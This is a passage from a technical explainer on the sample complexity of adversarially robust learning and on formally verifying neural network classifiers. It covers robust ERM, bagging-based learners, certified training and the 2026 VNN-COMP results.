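A verifier also searches a whole ball, but it could replace the oracle only if someone wrote down the true rule, which is rarely possible. Without that rule, the verifier can still check whether the network's label changes inside the ball.

A person can supply true labels, one at a time. Suppose a verifier finds points where the network's label changes, and a person decides whether each change is correct. This can catch changes that should not happen, but it can miss places where the label should change and doesn't. In the two-rule example, the verifier would prove that "always no" gives the same label throughout the ball, so the person would have no changes to check. If rule 1 is true, the mistake at 1100000000 would remain.

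To find that mistake, the person would have to search the ball without help. A ball of 56 strings is easy to search, but with 100 bits and five flips the ball contains about 79 million. Gourdeau proves that label queries cannot replace the comparing oracle in general, using rules that label exactly one string yes. If the allowed number of flips grows with k, a polynomial number of label queries can easily miss that string. The comparing oracle returns it as soon as the learner submits "always no" with a training example whose ball contains it.

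As a practical substitute, Gourdeau suggests simulating an adversary that can find points where the classifier and the truth differ, and describes this as a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training usually assumes that the true label is constant in the ball. If it is, the centre's label is also the label of every other point, and a verifier can replace the oracle, with no person needed, whenever it finishes its search. But the examples alone cannot confirm the assumption, which in the two-rule problem is true under rule 2 and false under rule 1.

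## Learning when the allowed changes are given in advance

Suppose that the correct label never changes inside a ball, and that the learner is told exactly which changes the classifier must withstand. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that reading (b), that no learner can get robustness from examples alone, is then false for every class of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Two papers from August and September 2026 proved the stronger result that, in the worst case over distributions, robustness needs no more examples than accuracy does, up to a constant factor.

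### VC dimension

All these results depend on the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier labels every number from t upwards positive and every number below t negative, so the class contains infinitely many classifiers, one for each t. The class can give a single point either label. But if a is less than b, no threshold labels a positive and b negative, so the class cannot label two points in all four ways, and v = 1. Intervals, which label the numbers between two limits positive, have v = 2. Linear classifiers with k inputs and a constant term have v = k + 1.

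A small VC dimension also limits how many ways a class can label a large set of points. Thresholds can label q points in only q + 1 of the 2^q possible ways. Sauer's lemma gives a bound for any class. A class of VC dimension v can label q ≥ v points in at most (eq/v)^v ways. For v = 10 and q = 600, that is about 10^22 of the 10^180 possible labellings. In ordinary learning, this limit is why a good fit to enough examples is evidence about new inputs, since a class that could produce every labelling would fit any data equally well.

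### Training against a perturbation map

A perturbation map assigns to each input x the set U(x) of changed versions that the classifier must withstand. The ε-ball around x is one choice, and the set of all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees is another. If U(x) contains only x, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning. The theorems below hold for every perturbation map and use the constant-in-the-ball meaning, so every point in U(x) should get the correct label of x.

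The natural way to use a known map is robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM. It chooses the classifier in the class that minimises the number of training examples whose set contains a point the classifier misclassifies. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the training examples are 0.2 and 0.3, labelled no, and 0.7, labelled yes. A threshold has to answer no up to 0.4 and yes from 0.6, so robust ERM picks some t above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6. Adversarial training approximates robust ERM for neural networks.

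### Hidden mistakes

Robust ERM works well for thresholds, but it can fail for other classes, even when v = 1. In Montasser and colleagues' counterexample, with n = 1,000, there are 3,000 inputs, all labelled yes, whose balls do not overlap. For every choice of 1,000 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs no at a single point in each chosen ball and yes everywhere else. None of these points is the centre of a ball, and no two classifiers output no at the same point.

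The VC dimension of this class is 1, because every classifier in it gives the same label to any two wrong points of a single classifier, and none gives the label "no" to both points when they are wrong points of different classifiers. Every classifier in the class also has zero ordinary error, because it is right at the centres.

Now suppose D produces only 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, each with equal probability, and the learner isn't told which 2,000. One classifier has all its wrong points in the other 1,000 balls, so its robust error is zero. But a learner that must choose from the class has to fail on 1,000 balls. After seeing 1,000 examples, it can avoid their balls, but at least 2,000 others remain, and at least half of those belong to inputs that D produces. On average over the possible choices of D, the learner fails on at least 500 of the 2,000 inputs, a robust error of at least 25%.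 Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every n into a single class with v = 1 for which no number of examples is enough.

A learner whose output always belongs to the class is called proper. An improper learner could answer yes everywhere, which has zero robust error but isn't a classifier in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class also solves the problem. No two of them are wrong at the same point, so the majority is right at every point of every ball.

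In ordinary learning, by contrast, choosing the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors is enough whenever v is finite. Training a network with a fixed architecture is also proper learning. If proper learning were failing, we would expect a gap in accuracy under attack between training and test images, like the one Schmidt and colleagues found. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for any interesting class of networks. If it does, the solution could still be a network, because one larger network can compute the vote of several smaller ones.

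### Voting over random halves of the data

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with finite v is robustly learnable for every perturbation map if the learner may be improper. Their learner used boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. The number of examples it needed grew roughly with v·v*, where v* is the dual VC dimension, meaning the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for v = 10. They asked whether the number of examples could grow in proportion to v alone, and suggested trying bagging, which trains classifiers on random parts of the data and combines them.

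Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging does achieve this. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof with a different kind of bagging. If the class contains a classifier with zero robust error, then a number of examples on the order of

(v + log(1/β)) / α

is enough for a robust error of at most α with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution and the perturbation map. Ordinary learning already requires this many in the worst case, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. If even the best classifier in the class has some robust error, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner comes within α of it with on the order of (v + log(1/β))/α² examples, which again matches ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for that case has an additional factor of about log² n.

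Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner draws many random subsets of the training data, including each example independently with probability 1/2, and runs robust ERM on each subset. It then labels each new input by majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

Voting helps because the vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong at that same point. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere in many balls, as in the class with hidden mistakes. But Montasser proves that for most new inputs, only a small share of robust ERMs, trained on different samples, misclassify any given point in the ball.

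The exact form of Hanneke and Shaeiri's method uses all 2^n subsets, which is impractical, but a random selection also works. Montasser's version draws its samples with replacement and needs on the order of v* + log(1/β) runs of robust ERM, which can all happen at the same time, unlike the rounds of boosting. Montasser also proves that some classes need this many runs. For v = 10, there are classes where any learner limited to 2,046 runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it gets or how it combines the results. In ordinary learning, a vote over three runs is enough to achieve the best possible rate. However, v* is much smaller for many natural classes, and for linear classifiers it is about the same as v.

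### Why the vote fails on at most 60v examples

In their short central proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri take n training examples and assume that some classifier in the class is right on all of U(xᵢ) for every example i. They leave out each example in turn, build the exact vote from the other n − 1, and check whether it is wrong anywhere in the left-out example's set. The number of times the vote fails, q, is at most 60v, however large n is.

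1. For each failure, pick one point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) where the vote is wrong. At least half of the subsets that lack example i must produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets.
2. On average, a subset therefore produces a classifier that is wrong at q/4 or more of the q chosen points. This is possible only if at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
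3. If q is at least v, Sauer's lemma allows at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of right and wrong answers at the q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16·(eq/v)^v) subsets.
4. A subset that contains example i never leads to an error at zᵢ, because robust ERM makes the classifier right on all of U(xᵢ). Every subset that produces this pattern therefore lacks the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do.

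Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q, but the right side grows only like a power of q. For v = 10 and q = 600, the left side is about 10^36 and the right side about 10^23, so q cannot be that large.

With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, if each example is left out in turn, the vote built from the rest therefore fails on at most 600 of the left-out examples, or 1%. Each left-out example works like a fresh input because the learner builds that vote without it, so a vote trained on 59,999 examples has an average robust error of at most 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes from the first t examples for many values of t, then combine them with another vote.

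The proof uses a single wrong point from each set U(x), so it holds whether the set contains two points or infinitely many. When the map is known, the unseen inputs on which Cordeiro and colleagues based their claim therefore change the number of examples needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor.

Larger sets of allowed changes can even make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable in the ordinary sense. If U(x) contains every input, only "always yes" and "always no" can be robust anywhere. If one of them has zero robust error, a single example is enough to identify it.

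### What the guarantee depends on

The learner must know the perturbation map, so Cordeiro and colleagues could reply that this is no longer learning from data alone.

If the sets are balls, though, the learner doesn't need to know the radius, only the distance function, which a person still has to choose. For each subset of examples, the learner can choose a classifier that stays correct out to the largest possible radius around all of them. If the class contains a classifier with zero robust error at the true ε, and a largest radius exists, the chosen classifier is correct at least out to ε. The proof requires only this of robust ERM, so the bound of 60v still holds.

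The class must also contain a good robust classifier. If the best one has a robust error of 40%, the theorem guarantees only an error close to 40%. Choosing a larger class to avoid this also increases v, and therefore the number of examples needed.

The learner must be able to compute robust ERM, at least approximately. For a network, this means finding weights that classify every point in the ball around each training example correctly, and checking even one ball exactly can take a lot of computation. Adversarial training checks only the points that its attack finds. If the attack misses a misclassified point, the trained network may still be wrong inside a training example's ball, so step 4 of the proof fails.

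The guarantee also covers only most new inputs. With α = 1%, one ball in a hundred may contain a counterexample, and the theorem does not identify which. Checking local robustness at a particular x̂, as in Cordeiro and colleagues' formula, still requires working from the weights.

The bounds are of little use for large networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights. With a million weights and α = 1%, the bound of 60v would require 6 billion examples. The corresponding bounds for ordinary accuracy are also far too large, yet networks become accurate with many fewer examples. The theorems compare worst cases. On a particular distribution, accuracy can require far fewer examples than robustness, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem. Even robustness required far fewer examples there than the general bound for linear classifiers, which have v =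 k + 1.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks withstands attacks on new images better than a single network does. Their theorem does not settle this, because adversarial training in practice only approximates robust ERM.

### The hypercube problems again

A robust classifier always exists in Prach and Lampert's hypercube problems, but they prove that every learner's average robust error is close to one half, even if the learner knows the map. The VC dimension of the class that contains the robust classifiers explains why this theorem seems to contradict the results above.

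The labelling φ of the corners can be any function, so the VC dimension of this class is the number of corners, 2^(k−1). For k = 17, that is 65,536, far more than the 1,000 examples the learner receives. The 2026 theorems guarantee success only when the number of examples is proportional to 65,536/α.

The linear rule that uses the tiny last coordinate belongs to a much smaller class, the linear classifiers with 17 inputs. This class has v = 18, so learning within it takes far fewer examples. But for nearly every φ, it contains no robust classifier, because a robust linear rule would have to compute φ from the other 16 coordinates. By Sauer's lemma, linear rules can label the 65,536 corners in at most about 10^68 ways, but there are about 10^19,728 possible functions φ. A learner could come close to the best robust error in the linear class and still do little better than guessing.

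Accuracy and robustness require about the same number of training examples when one class contains good classifiers for both and the learner's guarantee is relative to that class. In the hypercube problems, accuracy requires few examples because a tiny class is enough, while robustness requires an enormous class. Whether photographs resemble the hypercube problems depends on how simple a robust classifier for them can be, and nobody knows what VC dimension a class needs to contain one.

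### When the learner does not know the map

Without the perturbation map, reading (b) can be true even for thresholds. Suppose D produces the input 0, labeled no, and the input 1, labeled yes, each with probability one half. The perturbation set for 0 contains all numbers from 0 to s, and the set for 1 contains all numbers above s, up to 1. A learner that knows the map can read off s and answer yes above it, but without the map it must guess s, because every example is either 0 or 1, however many it sees. Any given classifier is right on both sets for at most one value of s. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every learner therefore almost certainly fails on at least one of the two inputs, so its robust error is at least one half.

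*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that can consult an attacker instead. A perfect attack oracle receives a classifier and a labelled example. It either confirms that the classifier is right on the example's whole set of allowed changes or returns a point in the set that the classifier gets wrong. Unlike the comparing oracle that Gourdeau and colleagues used, it needs only the map and the example's label, not the true rule.

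If s can take 1,024 known values, a learner that always tries the middle remaining value finds s with about ten queries. If s can be any real number, the exchange may never end, as with Gourdeau and colleagues' oracle. The relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force the best learner to make when it predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. This dimension is about log₂ N for N thresholds and infinite for all thresholds on a line, although v is 1 in both cases.

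Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class for every unknown map exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The number of examples can still be bounded using only v and v*, but the number of queries cannot. For 1,024 thresholds, every learner needs about five queries for some map, even if it knows D completely. In 2026, Montasser reduced their general upper bound on queries from exponential in v and v* to a polynomial in both, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

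Practical attacks such as PGD are not perfect oracles. For a fixed attack, the 2021 paper guarantees a small error against future attacks of the same kind, using a number of examples and calls to the attack roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension. It gives no guarantee against a stronger attack. The paper also considers a deployed classifier that learns from each successful attack once it sees the correct label. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of successful attacks can be limited to at most the Littlestone dimension.

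### Robustness to all but a small fraction of the ball

Another way to make the task easier is to relax the requirement that the classifier be right at every point in the ball. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ρ of the ball around it. They train by drawing random points from the ball and minimising the average loss over roughly the worst fraction ρ of them. The table gives percentages of test images for this and other training methods on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm.

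| Training | Labelled correctly | Right on at least 99% of the ball | Withstand a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| adversarial, with PGD | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Probabilistic training gave the best result for the property it was designed for and barely reduced accuracy. But the attack succeeded on nearly all of these images, slightly more than after ordinary training. The weaker property may be enough if changes are random, as with sensor noise, but it gives no protection against someone who searches for the worst change.

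Geometry explains much of the difference. In a high-dimensional Euclidean ball, a random change is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. With k = 10,000 dimensions, it typically moves the input by only about ε/100 in the direction that would hurt a linear classifier most, while an attacker can move it by the full ε. For two Gaussian clouds, Robey and colleagues prove that the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks like 1/√k for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink for ρ = 0.

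They also construct classes where learning the weaker property takes only a constant number of examples, while learning the full property takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ). But the weaker property is not always easier for a proper learner. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1, there is a class with v at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even for the weaker property. They adapt the class with hidden mistakes by making every classifier wrong on the same fraction ρ of each ball, the most the definition allows. Each classifier is also wrong on small regions of its own in some balls, which puts it over the limit there.

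This construction relies on the sharp cut-off at ρ. Raman and colleagues show that proper learning works for every class with finite v if the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier under a slightly stricter limit. When that stricter limit is zero, ordinary robust ERM is enough, and it produces a single classifier rather than a vote among several. The share of fresh inputs on which this classifier exceeds the limit ρ is at most α above the lowest worst-case robust error in the class. The number of examples needed grows roughly with v/(ρ²α²), which for ρ = α = 1% is 100 million times v, before constants and logarithms.

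In the original class with hidden mistakes, each mistake is a single point, which has no volume. Every classifier in the class is therefore correct on all but a zero fraction of each ball, so for any ρ, a proper learner can choose any of them.

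## Proving robustness of image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition

A verifier has to use the network's weights to check the ball around a particular image. For networks A and B, the earlier one-input examples, it was enough to evaluate the output at each kink. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and many layers, so a verifier must bound the outputs over whole regions.

### Searching for a counterexample

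Cordeiro and colleagues write the usual form of a specification as "for all x, if P(x), then Q(f(x))", where P describes the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. A verifier works on the negation of this property, searching for an x that makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. If it finds one, it reports "sat" (satisfiable) and returns x as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds.

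Take network C, which is network B with a much lower pulse:

C(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + (5/3)·[ReLU(x − 0.02) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.05) + ReLU(x − 0.08)]

The pulse is now 0.05 high. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 around x̂ = 0, C is robust because its output in the ball stays between 0 and 0.1. Since C(0) = 0, the negated property is that some x between −0.1 and 0.1 has C(x) > 0.2 or C(x) < −0.2. For a classifier with ten labels, the output condition becomes nine alternatives joined by "or", each stating that a particular wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

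The question must also describe the network. Weighted sums are linear equations, and each y = ReLU(z) becomes a choice: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. C has five ReLUs, so there are 32 combinations of choices, although only five occur in the ball. Once all the choices are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming, a standard method, can decide whether any x satisfies them. A network with thousands of ReLUs has far too many combinations to try one by one.

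### Interval bounds

The way to rule out many combinations at once with the least computation is to calculate a lowest and a highest possible value for every node, starting from the ranges of the inputs. The first row of this table gives these values for C over the whole ball. The table omits ReLU(x − 1), which is always 0 there.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.02) | ReLU(x − 0.05) | ReLU(x − 0.08) | Bounds on C(x) |
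|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.02 | −0.167 to 0.267 |
| −0.1 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.03 | 0 | 0 to 0.180 |
| 0.08 to 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.013 to 0.167 |

The upper bound for the whole ball combines the highest value of every term with a plus sign and the lowest value of the term with a minus sign:

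0.1 + (5/3)·(0.08 − 2·0 + 0.02) = 0.267.

This is above 0.2, so it proves nothing, but it isn't a counterexample either. No input produces these values together, because ReLU(x − 0.02) is 0.08 only at x = 0.1, where ReLU(x − 0.05) is 0.05, not 0. Interval arithmetic treats every node as if it could vary independently of the others. Albarghouthi gives the simple example of a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

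Splitting the ball solves the problem. With cuts at 0.05 and 0.08, the bounds in all three parts stay within 0.2 of C(0), which proves robustness for every point in the ball. The cuts don't have to fall on kinks. A program that halves every range it cannot settle also finds a proof, after examining seven ranges.

Halving input ranges works for a network with one input variable but not for images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once gives 2^784 boxes. For large networks, verifiers therefore use tighter bounds and split on the ReLUs instead of the pixels.

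### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

A linear bound keeps track of how a node depends on x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of the ReLU then lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above any line a·z whose slope a is between 0 and 1:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

To bound C from above, we replace each ReLU that has a plus sign with its upper line and the one that has a minus sign with its lower line. The result is a straight line in x, whose largest value on the ball is at one end. Terms in x can cancel, which is impossible with intervals.

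The slope a can be chosen freely. With a = 0, the bound is again 0.267. Albarghouthi describes a version in which the lower line is parallel to the upper one, so a = 0.25 for this ReLU and the bound falls to 0.225. The best choice is a = 0.4, which gives a bound of 0.2, just low enough to prove the property without splitting. In deeper networks, the verifier substitutes lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and each uncertain ReLU has its own slope to choose.

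When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU that could be on or off and computes new bounds for each case. It discards the cases that the new bounds settle and splits the rest again. In C, splitting on ReLU(x − 0.05) cuts the ball at 0.05, and linear bounds then give the true maximum, 0.1, on both sides.

If necessary, branching continues until every ReLU in a case is either on or off, and linear programming can settle the case. A verifier that does this is complete, meaning it reaches an answer for every ReLU network given enough time. A verifier is sound if it reports "unsat" only when the property holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the tool PyRAT as sound and complete for ReLU networks. An incomplete verifier computes bounds without branching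 and answers "unknown" if they are too loose.

### How hard the problem is

Exact verification of ReLU networks may take a very long time. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore yield fast solutions to every problem in NP.

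One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for v variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". A network can encode this with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true. One output subtracts all these values from 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could also bring this output to 1, so a second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The allowed inputs form a maximum-norm ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½). Finding a point in that ball where the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 solves the 3-SAT problem.

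Theorists often used a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Lower bounds on verification time that assume the hypothesis are therefore no longer justified. NP-completeness does not depend on it, and it is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would mean that all these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. The refutation also doesn't automatically produce a faster verifier, because translating a network into 3-SAT can add many variables.

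Worst cases are also a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. The tool Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its ReLUs are uncertain, without changing its function.

### Thirteen tools and 3,618 questions

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, up from seven a year earlier. Each of the 3,618 instances consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. The best tool on each group of instances then gets a score of 100 and the others get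 proportionally less, so the maximum score across the main track's 24 groups is 2,400.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344, as it had won in 2025. It computes linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts them by gradient ascent, and combines them with branch and bound. Second, with 2,278.6, was vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Bak's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. PyRAT was third, with 1,813.6.

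SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching adds. It runs a PGD attack, computes linear bounds once with fixed slopes and once with optimised ones, and then stops without branching. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Most of the difference was in proofs, where SuperSimple found 544 and α,β-CROWN found 1,982.

The table gives the winner's results on some groups of image classifiers.

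| Group | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, whereas Casadio and colleagues had to shrink their networks to 30 hidden nodes in 2022 to make verification feasible. But some of the VGG-16 instances allow changes to only a single pixel, so size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. These numbers also don't estimate robust accuracy, because the people who proposed the groups chose the instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that simple linear bounds could prove robust. For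 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed most of the instances that were easy to prove.

### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds during training. The loss that an attack finds in adversarial training may be far below the true maximum in the ball. Interval bounds give an estimate from the other side. The training program computes the lowest score that the correct label could have and the highest score that each wrong label could have, and calculates the loss for this combination. Then

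loss found by the attack ≤ true maximum loss in the ball ≤ loss from the intervals.

If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every wrong label's score, the network is provably robust around that training image. The bounds are computed with sums, products and ReLUs, so gradient descent can lower a loss computed from them.

However, the training program also penalises networks that are robust but hard to bound. If we replace the factor 5/3 in C with a variable c, the highest point of the pulse is 0.05 + 0.03c, so the network is robust up to c = 5. But the interval bound is 0.1 + 0.1c, which stays within 0.2 only up to c = 1. Interval training would therefore flatten the pulse much more than robustness requires. In a real classifier, the same penalty removes some patterns that the network needs for accuracy. MTL-IBP, the method used to train the networks below,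 reduces this effect by mixing the interval loss with the loss from an attack.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six of these networks to the competition. Before choosing instances, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives percentages, with ε measured in the maximum norm.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
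|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At a radius of 2/255, the standard network provably labels every point in the ball correctly for about two thirds of the test images. Ordinary training had achieved a much lower proportion on Fashion-MNIST, though the radius was larger and the images were different. So a network can be robust around many images that it never saw in training. But as in adversarial training, an engineer had to specify the ball and assume that every point in it has the same label.

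Accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The network trained for 8/255 labels only 57% of the images correctly. Robey and colleagues got much higher accuracy with adversarial training at the same radius, but they used a different network design and measured robustness with an attack instead of proofs.

Timeouts can also change how two networks compare. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard one's. But if all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so it isn't known which is more robust. At 8/255, where few cases time out, the standard network's robust accuracy must lie between 35.5% and 36.8%.

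Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computation in total without producing an answer. The 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier avoid this problem because each certificate requires only a single run of the network.

Kaulen picked 60 instances for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With a time limit averaging six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of the other two, but could not prove any instance robust.

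### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives about 0.93749994.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter, since (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware. According to Manino and colleagues, these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from neural network verifiers.

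Rounding can affect the linear bound of exactly 0.2 for network C, because the factor 5/3 has no exact binary representation. A program might calculate a bound just above or just below the limit. A careful verifier rounds every upper bound up, so it would have to reject the proof. After one split the bound is 0.1, so rounding no longer matters.

Rounding also complicated the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against another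 tool's proof.

A more direct solution is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%.

### Faults in verifiers

Verifiers can contain bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists, normally comes without a proof that others can check. In the competition, a wrong "unsat" usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample.

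This safeguard can be weak, as the results on vision transformers show. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, and α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 of the 56 points that separated it from a perfect score. The instances had been filtered to exclude known counterexamples, which left little chance of exposing an error, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. It is still possible that ACT handles these networks better.

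Some groups of instances test the verifiers themselves. One group consists of 3-SAT problems with known answers, translated into networks much as above. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, solved all 100 problems, but SuperSimple got 14 wrong. Another group, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track was also in this group.

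Vibecheck had no incorrect results, which is encouraging for a program written largely by an AI agent. But for most instances, nobody knows the right answer independently of the tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every "unsat" result to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

### What the specification file says

A sound verifier can still give a misleading answer if the file it receives doesn't express the intended property. Most tools read VNN-LIB, a language in which the user lists constraints on the inputs and outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in version 1.0, the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines for a digit classifier, because the file has to bound every pixel separately.

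The user must also negate the property by hand, which is easy to get wrong. For network B, the correct negation is that the output is above 0.2 or below −0.2. If the user writes these two conditions as separate assertions, VNN-LIB joins them with "and". No number satisfies both, so a sound verifier reports "unsat", and B appears robust even though B(0.05) = 0.65. With the same mistake for a classifier, the verifier searches for an image on which all nine wrong labels score higher than the correct one, so it can miss every image on which only some of them do.

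*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four deeper faults in version 1.0. The older format had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. Users could not specify whether they meant real numbers or, for example, 32-bit ones. The format also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered the right question.

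Version 2.0 of the specification format has a grammar, number types, support for several networks and a formal semantics, which its designers checked for consistency using the proof assistant Agda. Every benchmark group in the main track of the 2026 competition included a version 2.0 file. The tools could read most of these files, and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they could not read.

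The user still describes the counterexample, so version 2.0 would accept the mistaken "and". Vehicle and a similar language, CAISAR, avoid this mistake because their software generates the negated query.

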